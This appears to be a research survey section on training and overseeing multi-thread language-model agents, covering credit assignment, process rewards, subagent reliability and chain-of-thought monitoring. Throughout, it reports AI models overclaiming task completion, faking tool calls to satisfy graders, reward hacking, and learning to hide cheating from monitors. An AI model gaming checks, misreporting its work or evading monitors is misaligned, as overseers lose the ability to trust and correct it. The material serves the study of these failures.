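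*Traverse* (Ma, Aster and colleagues, 2026) restricts training to the last part of an attempt. Its web search agent works alone but faces a problem similar to that of a child thread at a join. When its context becomes cluttered, the agent writes a summary, clears the context, and continues from the question and the summary. Each clearing starts a new segment, so one search can produce many segments that share a final score.

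Ma and colleagues compared ways of sharing that score on 185 difficult search questions.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only, before reinforcement learning | 60.4 |
| Final score applied to all segments | 51.7 |
| The same, with each search given equal total weight | 57.8 |
| Final score applied only to the last segment | 65.2 |

Applying the score to every segment improved the agent at first but eventually made it worse than before. It almost stopped writing summaries and increasingly ran out of context. This was partly because a search with ten segments counted ten times in training. Correcting for this recovered some of the lost performance on these questions, but the agent then began to clear its context too often and repeat searches.

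In the successful version, the summaries get no direct training signal, because each one ends a segment that training skips. The final score therefore can't directly reinforce or correct a false summary. Training on the last segment may still change how the agent writes summaries, since the same model writes every segment. Ma and colleagues measured search performance rather than the accuracy of the summaries, so the size and direction of any change are unknown.

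A more precise method would estimate each message's contribution by comparing the actual result with the likely result if the child had sent something else. Of the systems in the survey of orchestration traces, only C3 estimates credit for individual messages in this way. Such a method would stop a useless message from getting credit for the group's success. It would still measure usefulness rather than truth, so a false "confirmed" would earn credit if it kept the parent from dropping a correct answer.

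### Two explanations of overclaiming

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for the overclaims in OverclaimBench. One is *specification gaming*, in which a model satisfies its training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. If a grader reads only the final report, a convincing claim that the task is complete may earn the same reward as completing it, with much less work.

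*Goal misgeneralization* can occur even if the grader never rewards a false claim. If the training tasks are short enough that the model always finishes them, "I reviewed every file" is always true, and a model that has learned to finish gets the same reward as one that has learned to claim that it finished. The two behave differently only after training, when a user gives them a task too long to finish, such as reviewing 500 files.

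Both explanations predict more overclaiming on long tasks, so the pattern in OverclaimBench fits either one. Training experiments could distinguish between them by varying task length and what the grader sees.

| Training tasks | Grader reads only the report | Grader compares the report with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Always short enough to finish | False claims are rare in training; if they appear on long tasks later, this points to misgeneralization | The same, because the grader has few false claims to correct |
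| Often too long for the model to finish | False claims can earn reward; if they increase during training, this points to specification gaming | False claims lose reward and should decrease |

The researchers would also have to test the model before reinforcement learning. Otherwise they could mistake a habit copied from its training text for an effect of the reward.

The evidence favours specification gaming in some cases, including OpenAI's account of o3. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. An attempt to satisfy a grader explains that behaviour much better than a harmless phrase carried over from easy tasks does.

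OpenAI's attempt to correct o3's false claims is harder to interpret. OpenAI trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure, yet the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete OverclaimBench runs. These models may have learned to admit when a task is impossible but not when they have left a long task unfinished. Other parts of their training may also have kept rewarding claims of success.

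For a child thread, the likelier explanation depends on what the grader sees. In Countdown, a program checks the parent's final expression, so a child can't earn reward by writing a message that impresses the grader. But if its training branches were always small enough to finish, a child in a similar system could learn to end every message with "searched all paths" and keep doing so on branches too large to finish. Where a person or model grades the parent's report, specification gaming is also possible, and it could appear in the parent's instructions before it appears in any child's message. To detect it, a tester should check whether parents ask their children about unfinished work less often as training proceeds.

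## Adding rewards for how a branch behaves and what it reports

Outcome reward leaves much of a return message unscored, so a designer can add *process rewards*, which score intermediate steps such as what a child thread did or what it reported. Sun and colleagues added them when training their Context-Folding agent because outcome reward alone led to two problems. The agent did token-heavy work in the main thread until it ran out of context, and it often continued with later work in a branch after finishing that branch's subtask.

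### How FoldGRPO scores a branch

Their method, FoldGRPO, keeps the final score Rᵢ of 0 or 1 for attempt i and adds a process reward Qᵢ,ₜ for each token t. The advantage becomes

Aᵢ,ₜ = (clip(Rᵢ + Qᵢ,ₜ, 0, 1) − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ still come from the group's final scores alone. The clip function raises any sum below 0 to 0 and lowers any sum above 1 to 1. Unlike in plain GRPO, a branch can get a different advantage from the thread that started it.

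Training then maximises the average, over all the tokens in the group, of

min(ρᵢ,ₜ Aᵢ,ₜ, clip(ρᵢ,ₜ, 0.8, 1.28) Aᵢ,ₜ).

The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it, both given the folded history. The limits of 0.8 and 1.28 keep a single update from changing a token's probability too much. Tool results get no training signal.

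Q is zero unless one of three penalties applies:

| Penalty | When it applies | Q | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfolded tokens | The main thread fills more than half of its context limit (16,384 of 32,768 tokens) | −1 | The main thread, except turns that create a branch |
| Out of scope | A judge decides that the branch acted outside its subtask | −0.2 | The whole branch |
| Failed tool call | A tool call fails | −1 | The turn that made the call |

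Sun and colleagues compared attempts in groups of eight. If four succeed, μ and σ are both 0.5, which gives these advantages:

| Process reward | Successful attempt | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| −0.2 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| −1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The right-hand column never changes because a failed attempt already scores 0 and the clip removes anything lower. The scope penalty therefore affects only successful attempts. In those, training still reinforces a branch that strayed, though less than one that did not, unless more than 80% of the group succeeds. Above that threshold, the straying branch's advantage is negative. With seven successes out of eight, for example, the penalty changes the advantage from +0.38 to −0.23.

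### A judge that reads only the message

The judge for the scope penalty, a small language model called GPT-5-nano, receives only the branch's instructions and return message. A branch can therefore avoid the penalty by staying in scope or by omitting out-of-scope work from that message.

Suppose a parent asks a branch to confirm a paper's publication date, and the branch also looks up where the authors worked. The judge can tell that the branch did this extra work only if the branch includes the second finding in its message.

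Leaving out the second finding could make the parent answer wrongly, which would discourage the omission. Let H be the parent's success rate when the branch mentions the extra work and F the rate when it does not. If the judge flags every mention, the branch's average score is 0.8H with the mention and F without it. Ignoring the division by σ, training favours the mention only if H is more than 1.25 times F. It would not favour reporting an extra finding that raised the parent's success rate from 50% to 60%.

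Outcome reward alone neither encourages nor discourages reporting dead ends and refused requests that don't help the parent, but the scope penalty encourages branches to leave them out. Sun and colleagues do not test whether branches do so. The penalty may mostly work as intended and keep branches in scope, in which case they would have nothing to leave out.

The penalty for failed tool calls is harder to avoid, because it depends on the tool's result rather than on the message. The penalty for unfolded tokens could shorten messages indirectly. Return messages take up space in the main thread, so a parent that asks for shorter ones is less likely to reach the length at which the penalty starts. This pressure was probably rare by the end of training, when the main thread averaged less than half that length.

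FoldGRPO clearly changed how the agent behaved on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward only | FoldGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 42.0% | 56.7% | 62.0% |
| Finished within the context limit | 80.6% | 73.8% | 93.5% |
| Scope accuracy | 0.774 | 0.762 | 0.895 |
| Average main-thread length, in tokens | 12,195 | 22,285 | 7,752 |

FoldGRPO produced eight more correct answers on 150 questions than outcome reward alone. The changes in scope accuracy and thread length were much larger. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, scope accuracy fell from 0.473 to 0.419 with outcome reward alone and rose to 0.754 with FoldGRPO.

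Scope accuracy is meant to measure how often branches stay on topic. If the scores come from the same kind of judge as the penalty, they depend on what the branches reported. A rise from 0.762 to 0.895 could then mean that fewer branches strayed, that those that strayed reported it less often, or both. Sun and colleagues could settle this by giving the judge the full records for a sample of branches and comparing its verdicts with those based on the reports alone.

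### Rewarding agreement with the record

The most direct fix is to show the judge the record during training too. The judge could then run the claim-by-claim check described earlier and lower the reward for contradicted claims and important omissions. FoldGRPO's token-level scores would also let a designer penalize only the summary, without penalizing good work that came before it.

A reward that penalises only false statements could favour the wrong report. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), agents reconcile orders with delivery records. One scripted agent makes an honest attempt but gets two quantities wrong and marks every order complete, so its report overstates its accuracy. Another skips required orders and writes a report that is literally true. The second agent is gaming the task, and only a check for omissions would catch it.

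FoldGRPO clips scores to between 0 and 1, which would also interfere with rewarding honest reports. A failed attempt already scores 0, so a penalty for a false report would have no effect, and neither would a bonus for an honest report in a successful attempt, which already scores 1. A designer would have to score reports separately from the task or change the limits.

A judge that read the records of all eight attempts at a question would read more than 800,000 tokens, since each attempt has more than 100,000. A program can check some claims, such as how many files a child opened, with far less compute.

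A child can also remove a contradiction between its message and its record by changing the record. If the judge accepts the sentence "all 48 paths checked" in the record as proof, training may reward the child for writing it in both places. Tool results are better evidence because the child doesn't write them.

The designer must also decide how to reward claims that can't be checked against the record. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a similar choice. They asked a model whether a Python function was correct. The answer "buggy" earned a reward r if the model gave an input that made the function fail. The answer "correct" was not checked and always earned b, so the model could earn b by bluffing that a buggy function was correct.

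If a share p of the model's proposed inputs work, an honest attempt earns an average reward of pr, so the model should stay honest when pr is greater than b, the reward for an unchecked "correct". One code model started with p = 0.735, so by this rule the reward for a working input, r, had to be at least 1.36 times b. Across seven conditions, which also included logic and mathematics problems, no run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model mostly bluffing. Some runs slightly below 1 also recovered, because practice raised p before bluffing became dominant.

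The full condition for a training step to increase honesty is

p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards problems on which the model still gives both answers, and κ is the pull towards answering "correct" that comes from training on functions that really are correct. This pull is strong at first and then fades, so runs just above the threshold became less honest before they recovered. In the code experiments, honesty fell nearly to zero before recovering. A designer who judged such a reward by its early results might abandon one that would have worked.

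Rewarding the honest answer too heavily caused a different error. At pr/b = 3, two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct functions as correct. In a security review, too low a reward could teach child threads to return "no flaw found" without a proper search, and too high a reward could teach them to report flaws that don't exist. Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded evidence that a program could check rather than agreement between a message and a record, so their results support this option only indirectly.

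### Rewarding admitted failure

A narrower option is to reward a child thread for admitting that it failed. Without such a reward, how often a model admits failure can depend heavily on chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) first taught a small model to admit failed attempts at four-number Countdown. They then trained it in 20 separate runs with the same outcome reward, which ignored admissions. At the end of training, the 20 models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures.

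Small differences in training changed how often models admitted their failures. In the most extreme of eight tests, Feng and colleagues continued training ten times from one saved point, changing only the random sampling, and the ten resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. Some model families varied less in smaller experiments.

The average fell only slightly, from 68% before reinforcement learning to 63% after it, with ten runs above the starting rate and ten below. This fits the earlier argument that an admission and a silent ending to the same failed attempt get the same advantage, so training favors neither on average and each run can drift.

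Rewarding admissions directly can increase or restore them, though Feng and colleagues' Countdown evidence comes from only one run in each of three settings. In their coding experiments, the reward alone had no effect once the model had stopped writing admissions. The demonstrations in Adaptive Parallel Reasoning contain no admissions, so a designer would have to add some before a reward for them could have any effect.

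Feng and colleagues also tried to preserve admissions of failure without rewarding them. On failed but correctly formatted attempts, they penalised the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. In the small model, this roughly halved the variation between runs but cut the share of puzzles solved by 6 percentage points. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the average admission rate was 80% with the penalty and 32% without it. False claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and the share of puzzles solved rose by 7 percentage points. Because the penalty preserves the model's starting behaviour, its usefulness depends on how reliably the model already reports failure.

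A reward for admitting failure can also teach a model to give up. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with mathematics problems, giving a reward of b for every "I don't know" and r for every correct answer. Their model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. By the same rule, answering is worthwhile only if b is less than about 70% of r. On harder problems, the model is less likely to be right, so this limit is lower.

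Rewarding only admissions that follow a real attempt would reduce this problem, but the grader would need the record to check that the attempt was real. It would also need to check whether the child had failed. A program can do this in Countdown by searching the child's branch, but in web research the parent's final score doesn't show which child missed something.

Admitting failure to a parent may also differ from reporting a problem to people. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained groups of agents on collective rewards and found persistent declines in reporting to humans in two of three oversight scenarios, although the agents mostly still recognised that something was wrong. In a whistleblowing scenario, reporting fell and later recovered. One proposed explanation for the declines is that training never rewarded the agents for reporting to anyone outside the group. Rewarding candour within the group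 may therefore not be enough to preserve reporting to an outside monitor.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues propose a reward that needs no judge and no labelled examples of misbehaviour. It is higher when a chain of thought predicts its own output better than other chains written for the same prompt do. For attempt i with prompt x, reasoning zᵢ and output oᵢ, the estimate is

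Îᵢ = log π(oᵢ | zᵢ, x) − log[(1/K) Σₖ π(oᵢ | zₖ, x)],

where K is the number of attempts, 16 in most of their experiments. Averaged over attempts, this approximates the mutual information between reasoning and output from below.

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of reasoning and 0.05 after each of the 15 other chains. The average over all 16 is about 0.097, so the estimate is log(0.8/0.097), or about 2.1. If the reasoning is so generic that the output is equally likely after all 16 chains, the estimate is zero. Anwar and colleagues divide the estimate by the output's length, scale it and cap it before adding it to the task reward.

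They tested it on three tasks with loopholes. In the coding task, the model could pass two visible tests without solving the general problem. In the mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number. In the third task, translating theorems into the proof language Lean, the checker accepted any statement that compiled, however empty. In some runs, a monitor also read the reasoning, and the model received a higher reward when the monitor detected no cheating.

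Penalising visible cheating taught the models to hide it. On the coding task, the model cheated less for about 400 steps, then resumed cheating with reasoning that fooled the monitor. Baker and colleagues used a similar task in 2025. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports that they also found that a model trained against a monitor can keep behaving badly while making this harder to detect.

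Adding the new reward eliminated cheating on the coding task during training, kept it from emerging in mathematics and reduced it in Lean. It also made the reasoning more complete. In Lean, a judge's score for how well the reasoning covered the needed steps rose from about 1 to 2.5 out of 4. But a high coverage score doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is faithful. In mathematics, the model trained against the monitor without the new reward scored 3.27, almost the same as the 3.33 with it, even though its reasoning had become a poor guide to its answers.

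*Monitorability Is Trainable* applies the idea as a separate training stage to models that the researchers had deliberately made hard to monitor. It also penalises changes in which outputs follow a given chain of thought, to discourage the model from inventing a private code. Before this stage, one coding model cheated 86.3% of the time, and a monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterwards, the model cheated 26.6% of the time and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest solutions. Without the penalty on private codes, the monitor caught 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20.1%. The researchers leave open whether the method would work as well on problems that arise naturally in stronger models.

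More informative reasoning can be longer. On a set of difficult science questions, one model's average chain grew from 71 to 115 sentences. If child threads grew longer too, the parent wouldn't have to read the extra text, but the operator would have to pay to generate it.

The reward can also encourage a model to repeat its answer instead of explaining it. Anwar and colleagues told one model that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The model then wrote the answer at least twice in 55.1% of its chains, compared with 3.8% under an ordinary prompt. The estimated information rose only from 0.051 to 0.064, partly because repetition adds little when other chains lead to the same answer.

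This reward can work at a join without anyone reading the message, but the designer must choose what counts as reasoning and what counts as output. If the child's record is the reasoning and its message is the output, the reward makes the record a better guide to the message but does not make the message true. For example, if a child writes "I'll stop at 12 and say I tried all 48" in its record and then does so, the record reveals that the message is false. A monitor that reads the record could catch this, but a parent that reads only the message could not.

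If the message counts as the reasoning and the parent's answer as the output, the reward favours messages that help predict the answer. It would still not reward the child in the founding-year example for mentioning the restricted file. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not apply to properties of the process that led to an output.

### Leaving the reasoning unrewarded

The other approach is to score only results and not show graders the reasoning. This removes the direct incentive to make the reasoning look good, and it has few drawbacks if developers already have a reliable way to score the task. The main argument for it is the evidence that penalties can make cheating harder to detect.

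Rewarding only the task outcome does not guarantee informative reasoning. In Anwar and colleagues' mathematics and Lean tasks, the reasoning became misleading under task reward alone, and adding a penalty from a monitor made it more so. In an older experiment with an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic found that outcome reward at first made the model more likely to disclose hints it had used, but its faithfulness score then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

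Training on outputs can also affect reasoning indirectly, because the same model writes both. *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites 2026 work by Hadida and colleagues in which rewarding only outputs produced hidden reasoning that spread to tasks outside the training set. Korbak and colleagues say that if developers use a monitor to find flaws in their training tasks, fix them and train again, they may gradually select for models whose reasoning doesn't alert the monitor.

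The rule is harder to apply to return messages because a message is both the child's output, which a developer might see no harm in grading, and part of the text that the parent and a monitor read. FoldGRPO's scope judge already grades messages. If its penalty teaches branches to omit out-of-scope work from their messages, they could start omitting it from their records too, and then even a monitor with the full record would miss it. Applying the penalty only to message tokens would reduce the direct pressure on the record but could not rule out such omissions.

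Keeping reasoning hidden from graders also takes care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

OpenAI made a similar mistake and found no measurable loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the added concern. The remaining concern is that training could have removed rare statements without changing the overall monitorability score. For example, a model might have mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader might have marked down only those attempts.

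OpenAI found its error with a system that scans training runs for graders that could see the reasoning. In a model with child threads, such a scan would have to cover every child's record as well as the parent's chain of thought. It would also need a rule for return messages, because a grader that reads the parent's context can see them.

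## What the parent does with the messages it receives

Rewards can change what a child thread writes, but the parent still determines how the message is used. It may detect a false message or misuse a fully accurate one. Comparing the message with the thread record can't show which will happen, so the parent's use of messages requires separate evidence.

### A true quotation about the wrong princess

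*PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for answering questions about very long documents. Software cuts the document into chunks and gives one to each child. The parent never sees the document. It sends a query to all the children at once, and each must return either an exact quotation with a short answer or the single word "Unknown". The software drops the "Unknown" replies, and the parent reads the rest and can send another query. Li and colleagues trained only the parent, with outcome reward. On documents of 896,000 tokens, a small parent model answered 85.4% of questions correctly.

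One of its failures was on the question "Who is the husband of Princess Elene of Georgia?" A first query established that Elene was the daughter of Heraclius II and the mother of Solomon II of Imereti. The parent then asked for her husband. One child had a chunk about a different woman, Grand Duchess Elena Vladimirovna of Russia, and returned the sentence "Her husband was Prince Nicholas of Greece and Denmark". Another returned a passage saying that Solomon II was the son of Prince Archil of Imereti and his wife Helene, a daughter of Heraclius II. Together with the earlier finding, that passage gives the correct answer, Archil, but the parent answered Nicholas.

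A program that looked for the quotation in the child's chunk would have found it. The child's error was to interpret "her" as Elene of Georgia. Li and colleagues attribute the error to the threads' isolation. The child had only the query and its chunk, which didn't specify whose daughter the parent needed to identify. The parent had that information but no access to the source, so it couldn't check who "her" was.

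In another case, the parent resolved a conflict by asking follow-up questions. The original question was which French ace pilot and adventurer flew the aircraft *L'Oiseau Blanc*. One child returned François Coli, two returned Charles Nungesser and Coli together, and one returned the painter Jean Metzinger. The parent ignored the Metzinger answer, which came with a quotation about a painting called *L'Oiseau bleu*, and sent separate queries about the two pilots. The replies described Nungesser as an ace and adventurer and Coli mainly as a navigator, so the parent chose Nungesser.

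The wording of the quotations may explain the different outcomes. The quotation about Metzinger named the painting, which made the mismatch visible, while the one about Prince Nicholas contained only a pronoun. The conflict between the pilots' names was also visible, but the parent had to combine two replies to notice the conflict over Elene's husband.

### How often parents accept a false message

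Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, planted errors in subag
summaries to measure how often parents accept them. They asked 14 models to summarise sets of three documents, drawn from 30 research papers and 15 nineteenth-century novels. Each model could call a subagent that returned a five-sentence summary of one document, but not its text. The researchers prepared these summaries in advance and replaced one main claim in each with a false one. For example, one summary said that the Transformer relies on convolution, an older technique, instead of attention.

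On average, the false claim reached the final summary 40.1% of the time, with a range of 22.5% to 61.4% across models. A model could also drop the claim while condensing the text, so the other 59.9% is not a detection rate. In six of the models, even true claims from correct summaries reached the final summary only 68.1% of the time, compared with 39.0% for false ones.

The models adopted 24.0% of the false claims about papers published before their training data ended and 55.4% of those about newer papers. A parent often delegates reading because it lacks the information, so the higher figure is probably closer to the rate in ordinary use.

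Parents relied on subagents even more when answering multiple-choice questions about long texts. Seven models could request a report of eight to ten sentences from a subagent that had read the text. When the researchers altered one decisive sentence in the report to support a wrong option, the models chose that option 94.7% of the time. They scored 99.2% with correct reports and 40.3% with no report, so trusting the report was sensible, and they had little else to judge it by. Some of the misleading reports in OverclaimBench's delegation experiment could have come from parents that similarly trusted and relayed a child's false claim.

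Yang and colleagues also tried three instructions on six models in the summary task:

| Instruction to the parent | False claims adopted | True claims kept when the message was correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 68.1% |
| Compare each report with what you already know | 29.3% | 63.7% |
| If a report conflicts with what you know, start a different follow-up check | 35.2% | 69.9% |
| Tell the user about conflicting claims | 38.0% | 66.4% |

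Having the parent compare reports with its prior knowledge blocked the most false claims, but also led it to reject some true ones. The comparison helped least with the least familiar material. The parent's adoption of false claims fell from 33.0% to 11.4% for novels, but only from 58.2% to 54.1% for recent papers.

Yang and colleagues favour the follow-up check as the best balance. The experiment may understate the check's value, because the subagent returned the same stored text however the parent worded its second request, so asking again could never produce counter-evidence. But two models accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and three of the other four adopted more false claims with the instruction than without it.

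### Doubts that don't travel

A parent may doubt a message and pass it on anyway. In Yang and colleagues' tests with web search and calculations, agents that adopted a corrupted result warned the user in only 4.2% of their answers. Yet when two Qwen models adopted a wrong number from a calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time, and often contained the correct value. Some of these conflicts were only about rounding or formatting. If a thread with both a parent and children behaved this way, its parent would receive the wrong number without a warning.

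A child thread's doubt about its answer can also be lost before the join. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes its tests of the model, reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. If a child did this, its message would give the parent no reason to check the answer.

A model may also become more honest about its own work without becoming more sceptical of others. According to Anthropic, the later Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task, but it accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. This is only a loose guide to how the model would treat a child's findings, because claims of authorisation are about permission.

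### Who the message seems to come from

When Yang and colleagues put the same false summaries in the user's message instead of a subagent's reply, the parent adopted them about as often. Labels that distinguish one subagent from another may matter more. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave a parent four subagents. One had a risky goal, such as carrying out an instruction hidden in a web page, and the other three served the user. In most tasks, the parent also saw a label for each subagent giving its model, its capability tier or whether it belonged to the parent's model family. Some labels were false.

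The parent obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with reversed labels, so much of the effect was on whom the parent asked. The risky response determined what the system did in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. Labels also affected how the parent weighed evidence. After contradicting evidence had arrived, swapping the displayed model names raised adoption of the risky response from 58.0% to 69.9%. In the paired examples that Mao and colleagues describe, the models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

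Across 16 systems, parents acted on the risky response in an average of 72.0% of cases where another subagent had contradicted it. When the parent could choose how many subagents to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any response. Consulting all four reduced this to 48.8%.

Children that all run on the parent's model have no family labels to swap, and they don't normally start with a hidden goal, though one could pick up a harmful instruction from a web page. Role names might have a similar effect to family labels. The parent in Kimi K2.5 names the children it creates, and it might give more weight to a message from "security expert" than to the same message from "worker 3". Researchers could test this conjecture by swapping the names and keeping the messages the same.

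### When every message has to be right

Small error rates add up when a parent needs all its children's messages. If eight messages are each faithful with probability 0.95 and their errors are independent, the probability that all eight are faithful is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. With 32 children, as in the video example from *Kimi K2.5*, it falls to 19%. For all eight messages to be faithful 90% of the time, each would have to be faithful 98.7% of the time.

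The result also depends on how often the parent adopts false messages. If it adopted 40.1% of them, the rate for false claims in the summary task, there would be an 85% chance that it adopted no false message out of the eight. At the 94.7% rate from the reading reports, the chance would be 68%, almost the same as with no checking. The calculation also assumes that the parent needs every message. If the children are making alternative attempts at one problem, a false "no solution" from one may do no harm.

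PARSER's results suggest that the number of children matters in practice. A 7,000-token document fills two chunks, and an 896,000-token document fills about 220. When Li and colleagues replaced the children with a weaker model, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.6% on the shortest documents and from 85.4% to 69.3% on the longest. The questions and the passages needed to answer them were the same at both lengths. The most likely cause of the larger drop is false answers from children reading the extra, irrelevant chunks.

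Children that share weights are probably not independent. They have the same gaps in knowledge and tendencies from training, and they often receive the same instructions. Random sampling makes their texts differ, but it doesn't give any of them knowledge that the model lacks. In PARSER, every child also receives the same query, so an ambiguous name in it is ambiguous for all of them.

Shared errors don't necessarily lower the 66% chance that all eight messages are faithful. That chance can range from 60%, if no two errors ever coincide, to 95%, if they always do. But if errors always coincide, a failure means that all eight messages are wrong together, and the parent has no disagreement to alert it.

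Shared errors therefore make agreement weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child reviewing faulty code misses the flaw 20% of the time. If errors were independent, two children would both miss it 4% of the time, and eight would all miss it about three times in a million. Now suppose that in 15% of cases the flaw is of a kind the model never detects. Each child can still miss 20% of flaws overall, but the chance that every child misses the flaw is about 15% whether there are two children or eight.

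Nobody appears to have measured how strongly the errors of such children are related. Mao and colleagues report that parents still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of cases after a correction from a subagent in the same model family, and in 3.3% after a correction from one in another family. That result is about how parents responded to correction, not whether models in the same family make the same mistakes.

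Children that share weights can still provide separate evidence if they read different material. In the aircraft example, two children read different chunks, and each found Nungesser and Coli named together. Their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two children that read the same passage, although the two chunks could still repeat an error from one source.

### What checking costs

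| Check | Extra cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the result directly | Very little, if a program can do it | A wrong solution | A false claim that nothing was found |
| Follow a pointer to the evidence | A few tokens in the message, plus a lookup | Invented or misread evidence | Anything the child left out |
| Read a sample of thread records | Often tens of thousands of tokens per record | Overclaims and omissions | Errors in the records not sampled |
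| Run the thread again | About as much as the first run | Chance errors | Errors the model repeats |

Direct tests should come first wherever the result allows them, as with a Countdown expression. A designer can make more results testable by asking children to return them in a form that a program can check. For instance, a child that reports a bug could return an input that triggers it.

Pointers add little overhead. In the Elene case, a quotation alone was not enough to expose the error, but the source article's title or access to the surrounding paragraph probably would have been. The parent would need to look up only the evidence its answer depends on. Pointers help little when a thread reports "no flaw found", because there is no single passage to open.

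Checking such claims requires reading the record or repeating the work. In the Context-Folding example, each branch discarded about 25,000 tokens. If one of eight such branches returns a false message, reading two of their records at random takes about 50,000 tokens and has a 25% chance of including the right one. The same effort is better spent on records chosen by how much depends on them. A separate thread can do the reading, which keeps the text out of the parent's context, but its verdict is another message that the parent has to trust.

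Running a thread again is most useful when something changes, such as the wording, the sources or the model. PARSER keeps each child's processed chunk in the key-value cache, so a repeat question takes fairly little compute, mainly to process the new query. Elsewhere, the added time can be substantial. When Mao and colleagues required one parent model to verify before acting, the average time per task rose from 153 to 341 seconds in one agent program. In another, where few safer responses reached the parent, the same requirement worsened six of their eight measures of vulnerability.

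The check also has to come before any action the parent can't undo. In Mao and colleagues' runs where all four subagents replied and contradicting evidence arrived, the risk spread in 13.4% of those where the parent corrected course before its first action, and in 56.5% of those where it did so afterwards. A parent drafting an answer can check its children's messages at the end, but one about to delete files based on a child's message has to check first.

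## Monitoring reasoning that is split across threads

A parent checks a thread's message to see whether the result is right. A monitor may need text that the parent can safely ignore, because the monitor looks for signs that the thread misbehaved while producing that result.

Korbak and colleagues argue that models that reason in human language give developers a rare opportunity to look for the intent to misbehave. They recommend adding monitoring to other safety methods, because it misses some misbehaviour, and warn that it may be fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) supports the basic idea, finding that reading the reasoning can reveal far more misbehaviour than reading actions and outputs alone, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. The paper behind it, *Monitoring monitorability*, argues that for most practical purposes the reasoning has to be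 monitorable but not necessarily faithful.

A monitor can read a single chain as one text, in the order the model wrote it, whereas parallel threads produce several texts at once. The parent's transcript looks most like the model's reasoning, but it may be a small part of the total. Each child's record is also shorter than the single chain it helps to replace, so if longer reasoning is easier to monitor, a monitor that reads the threads one at a time may lose some of that benefit.

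### Four scopes for a monitor

Suppose an AI office assistant organises a team outing. Company rules require a manager's approval for any event that costs more than $500. The parent thread spawns three child threads to book a boat, a lunch and a coach, without giving them a budget. They pay $210, $190 and $160, and each returns only "booked for Friday". The outing costs $560 and nobody has approved it. No thread set out to break the rule, and none contains the whole plan with its prices.

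Whether a monitor notices an unfaithful summary depends on how much of the text it reads. The token counts in the table come from a publication search that Sun and colleagues describe, which had one parent thread and four branches.

| What the monitor reads | Tokens in the publication search | What it finds in the outing | What it misses in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent alone | Under 6,000 | Three bookings to make | Everything the children did or reported |
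| The parent plus the return messages | About 6,000 | Three bookings made | Whatever the messages leave out |
| Each thread separately | About 107,000, in five readings | Three prices, each under $500 | Anything that depends on several threads |
| All records together | About 107,000, in one reading | A total of $560 | Reasoning that no thread wrote down, and details that get lost in a very long text |

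Adding the messages to the parent's transcript adds little text, and it would have been enough here if the children had included their prices. Going beyond the messages means reading about 18 times as much text. One long reading also takes more computation than several short ones. The part of the computation that grows with the square of the text's length is about 4.5 times as large for one reading of 107,000 tokens as for five separate readings.

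With enough threads, a monitor can no longer read all the records in a single context window. A hundred child threads with records of 25,000 tokens each would produce 2.5 million tokens, about five times the smallest context window among the proprietary models in OverclaimBench. The monitor would have to divide the records among copies of itself and combine their notes. Those notes are also return messages, and they can omit things for the same reasons the child threads' messages can.

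Reading every thread separately scales better but produces more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless threads, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 63% of harmless runs with 100 threads. A person who has to investigate most runs will probably stop checking them carefully.

Some checks across threads can be done without reading them. A program that adds up the payments for each event would catch the outing with almost no computation. But somebody has to know in advance which numbers to add, so the program can't replace a reader when nobody anticipated the problem.

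The monitor also has to read the reasoning in time to prevent harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes blocking an agent's actions before they cause harm as a core approach to oversight. In the outing, all three children have paid before the parent receives any message, so a monitor that reads only at the join can help investigate the overspending but can't prevent it. A monitor attached to each child while it runs could stop a suspicious payment, but it would need a running total from the other threads to detect a problem with the last payment.

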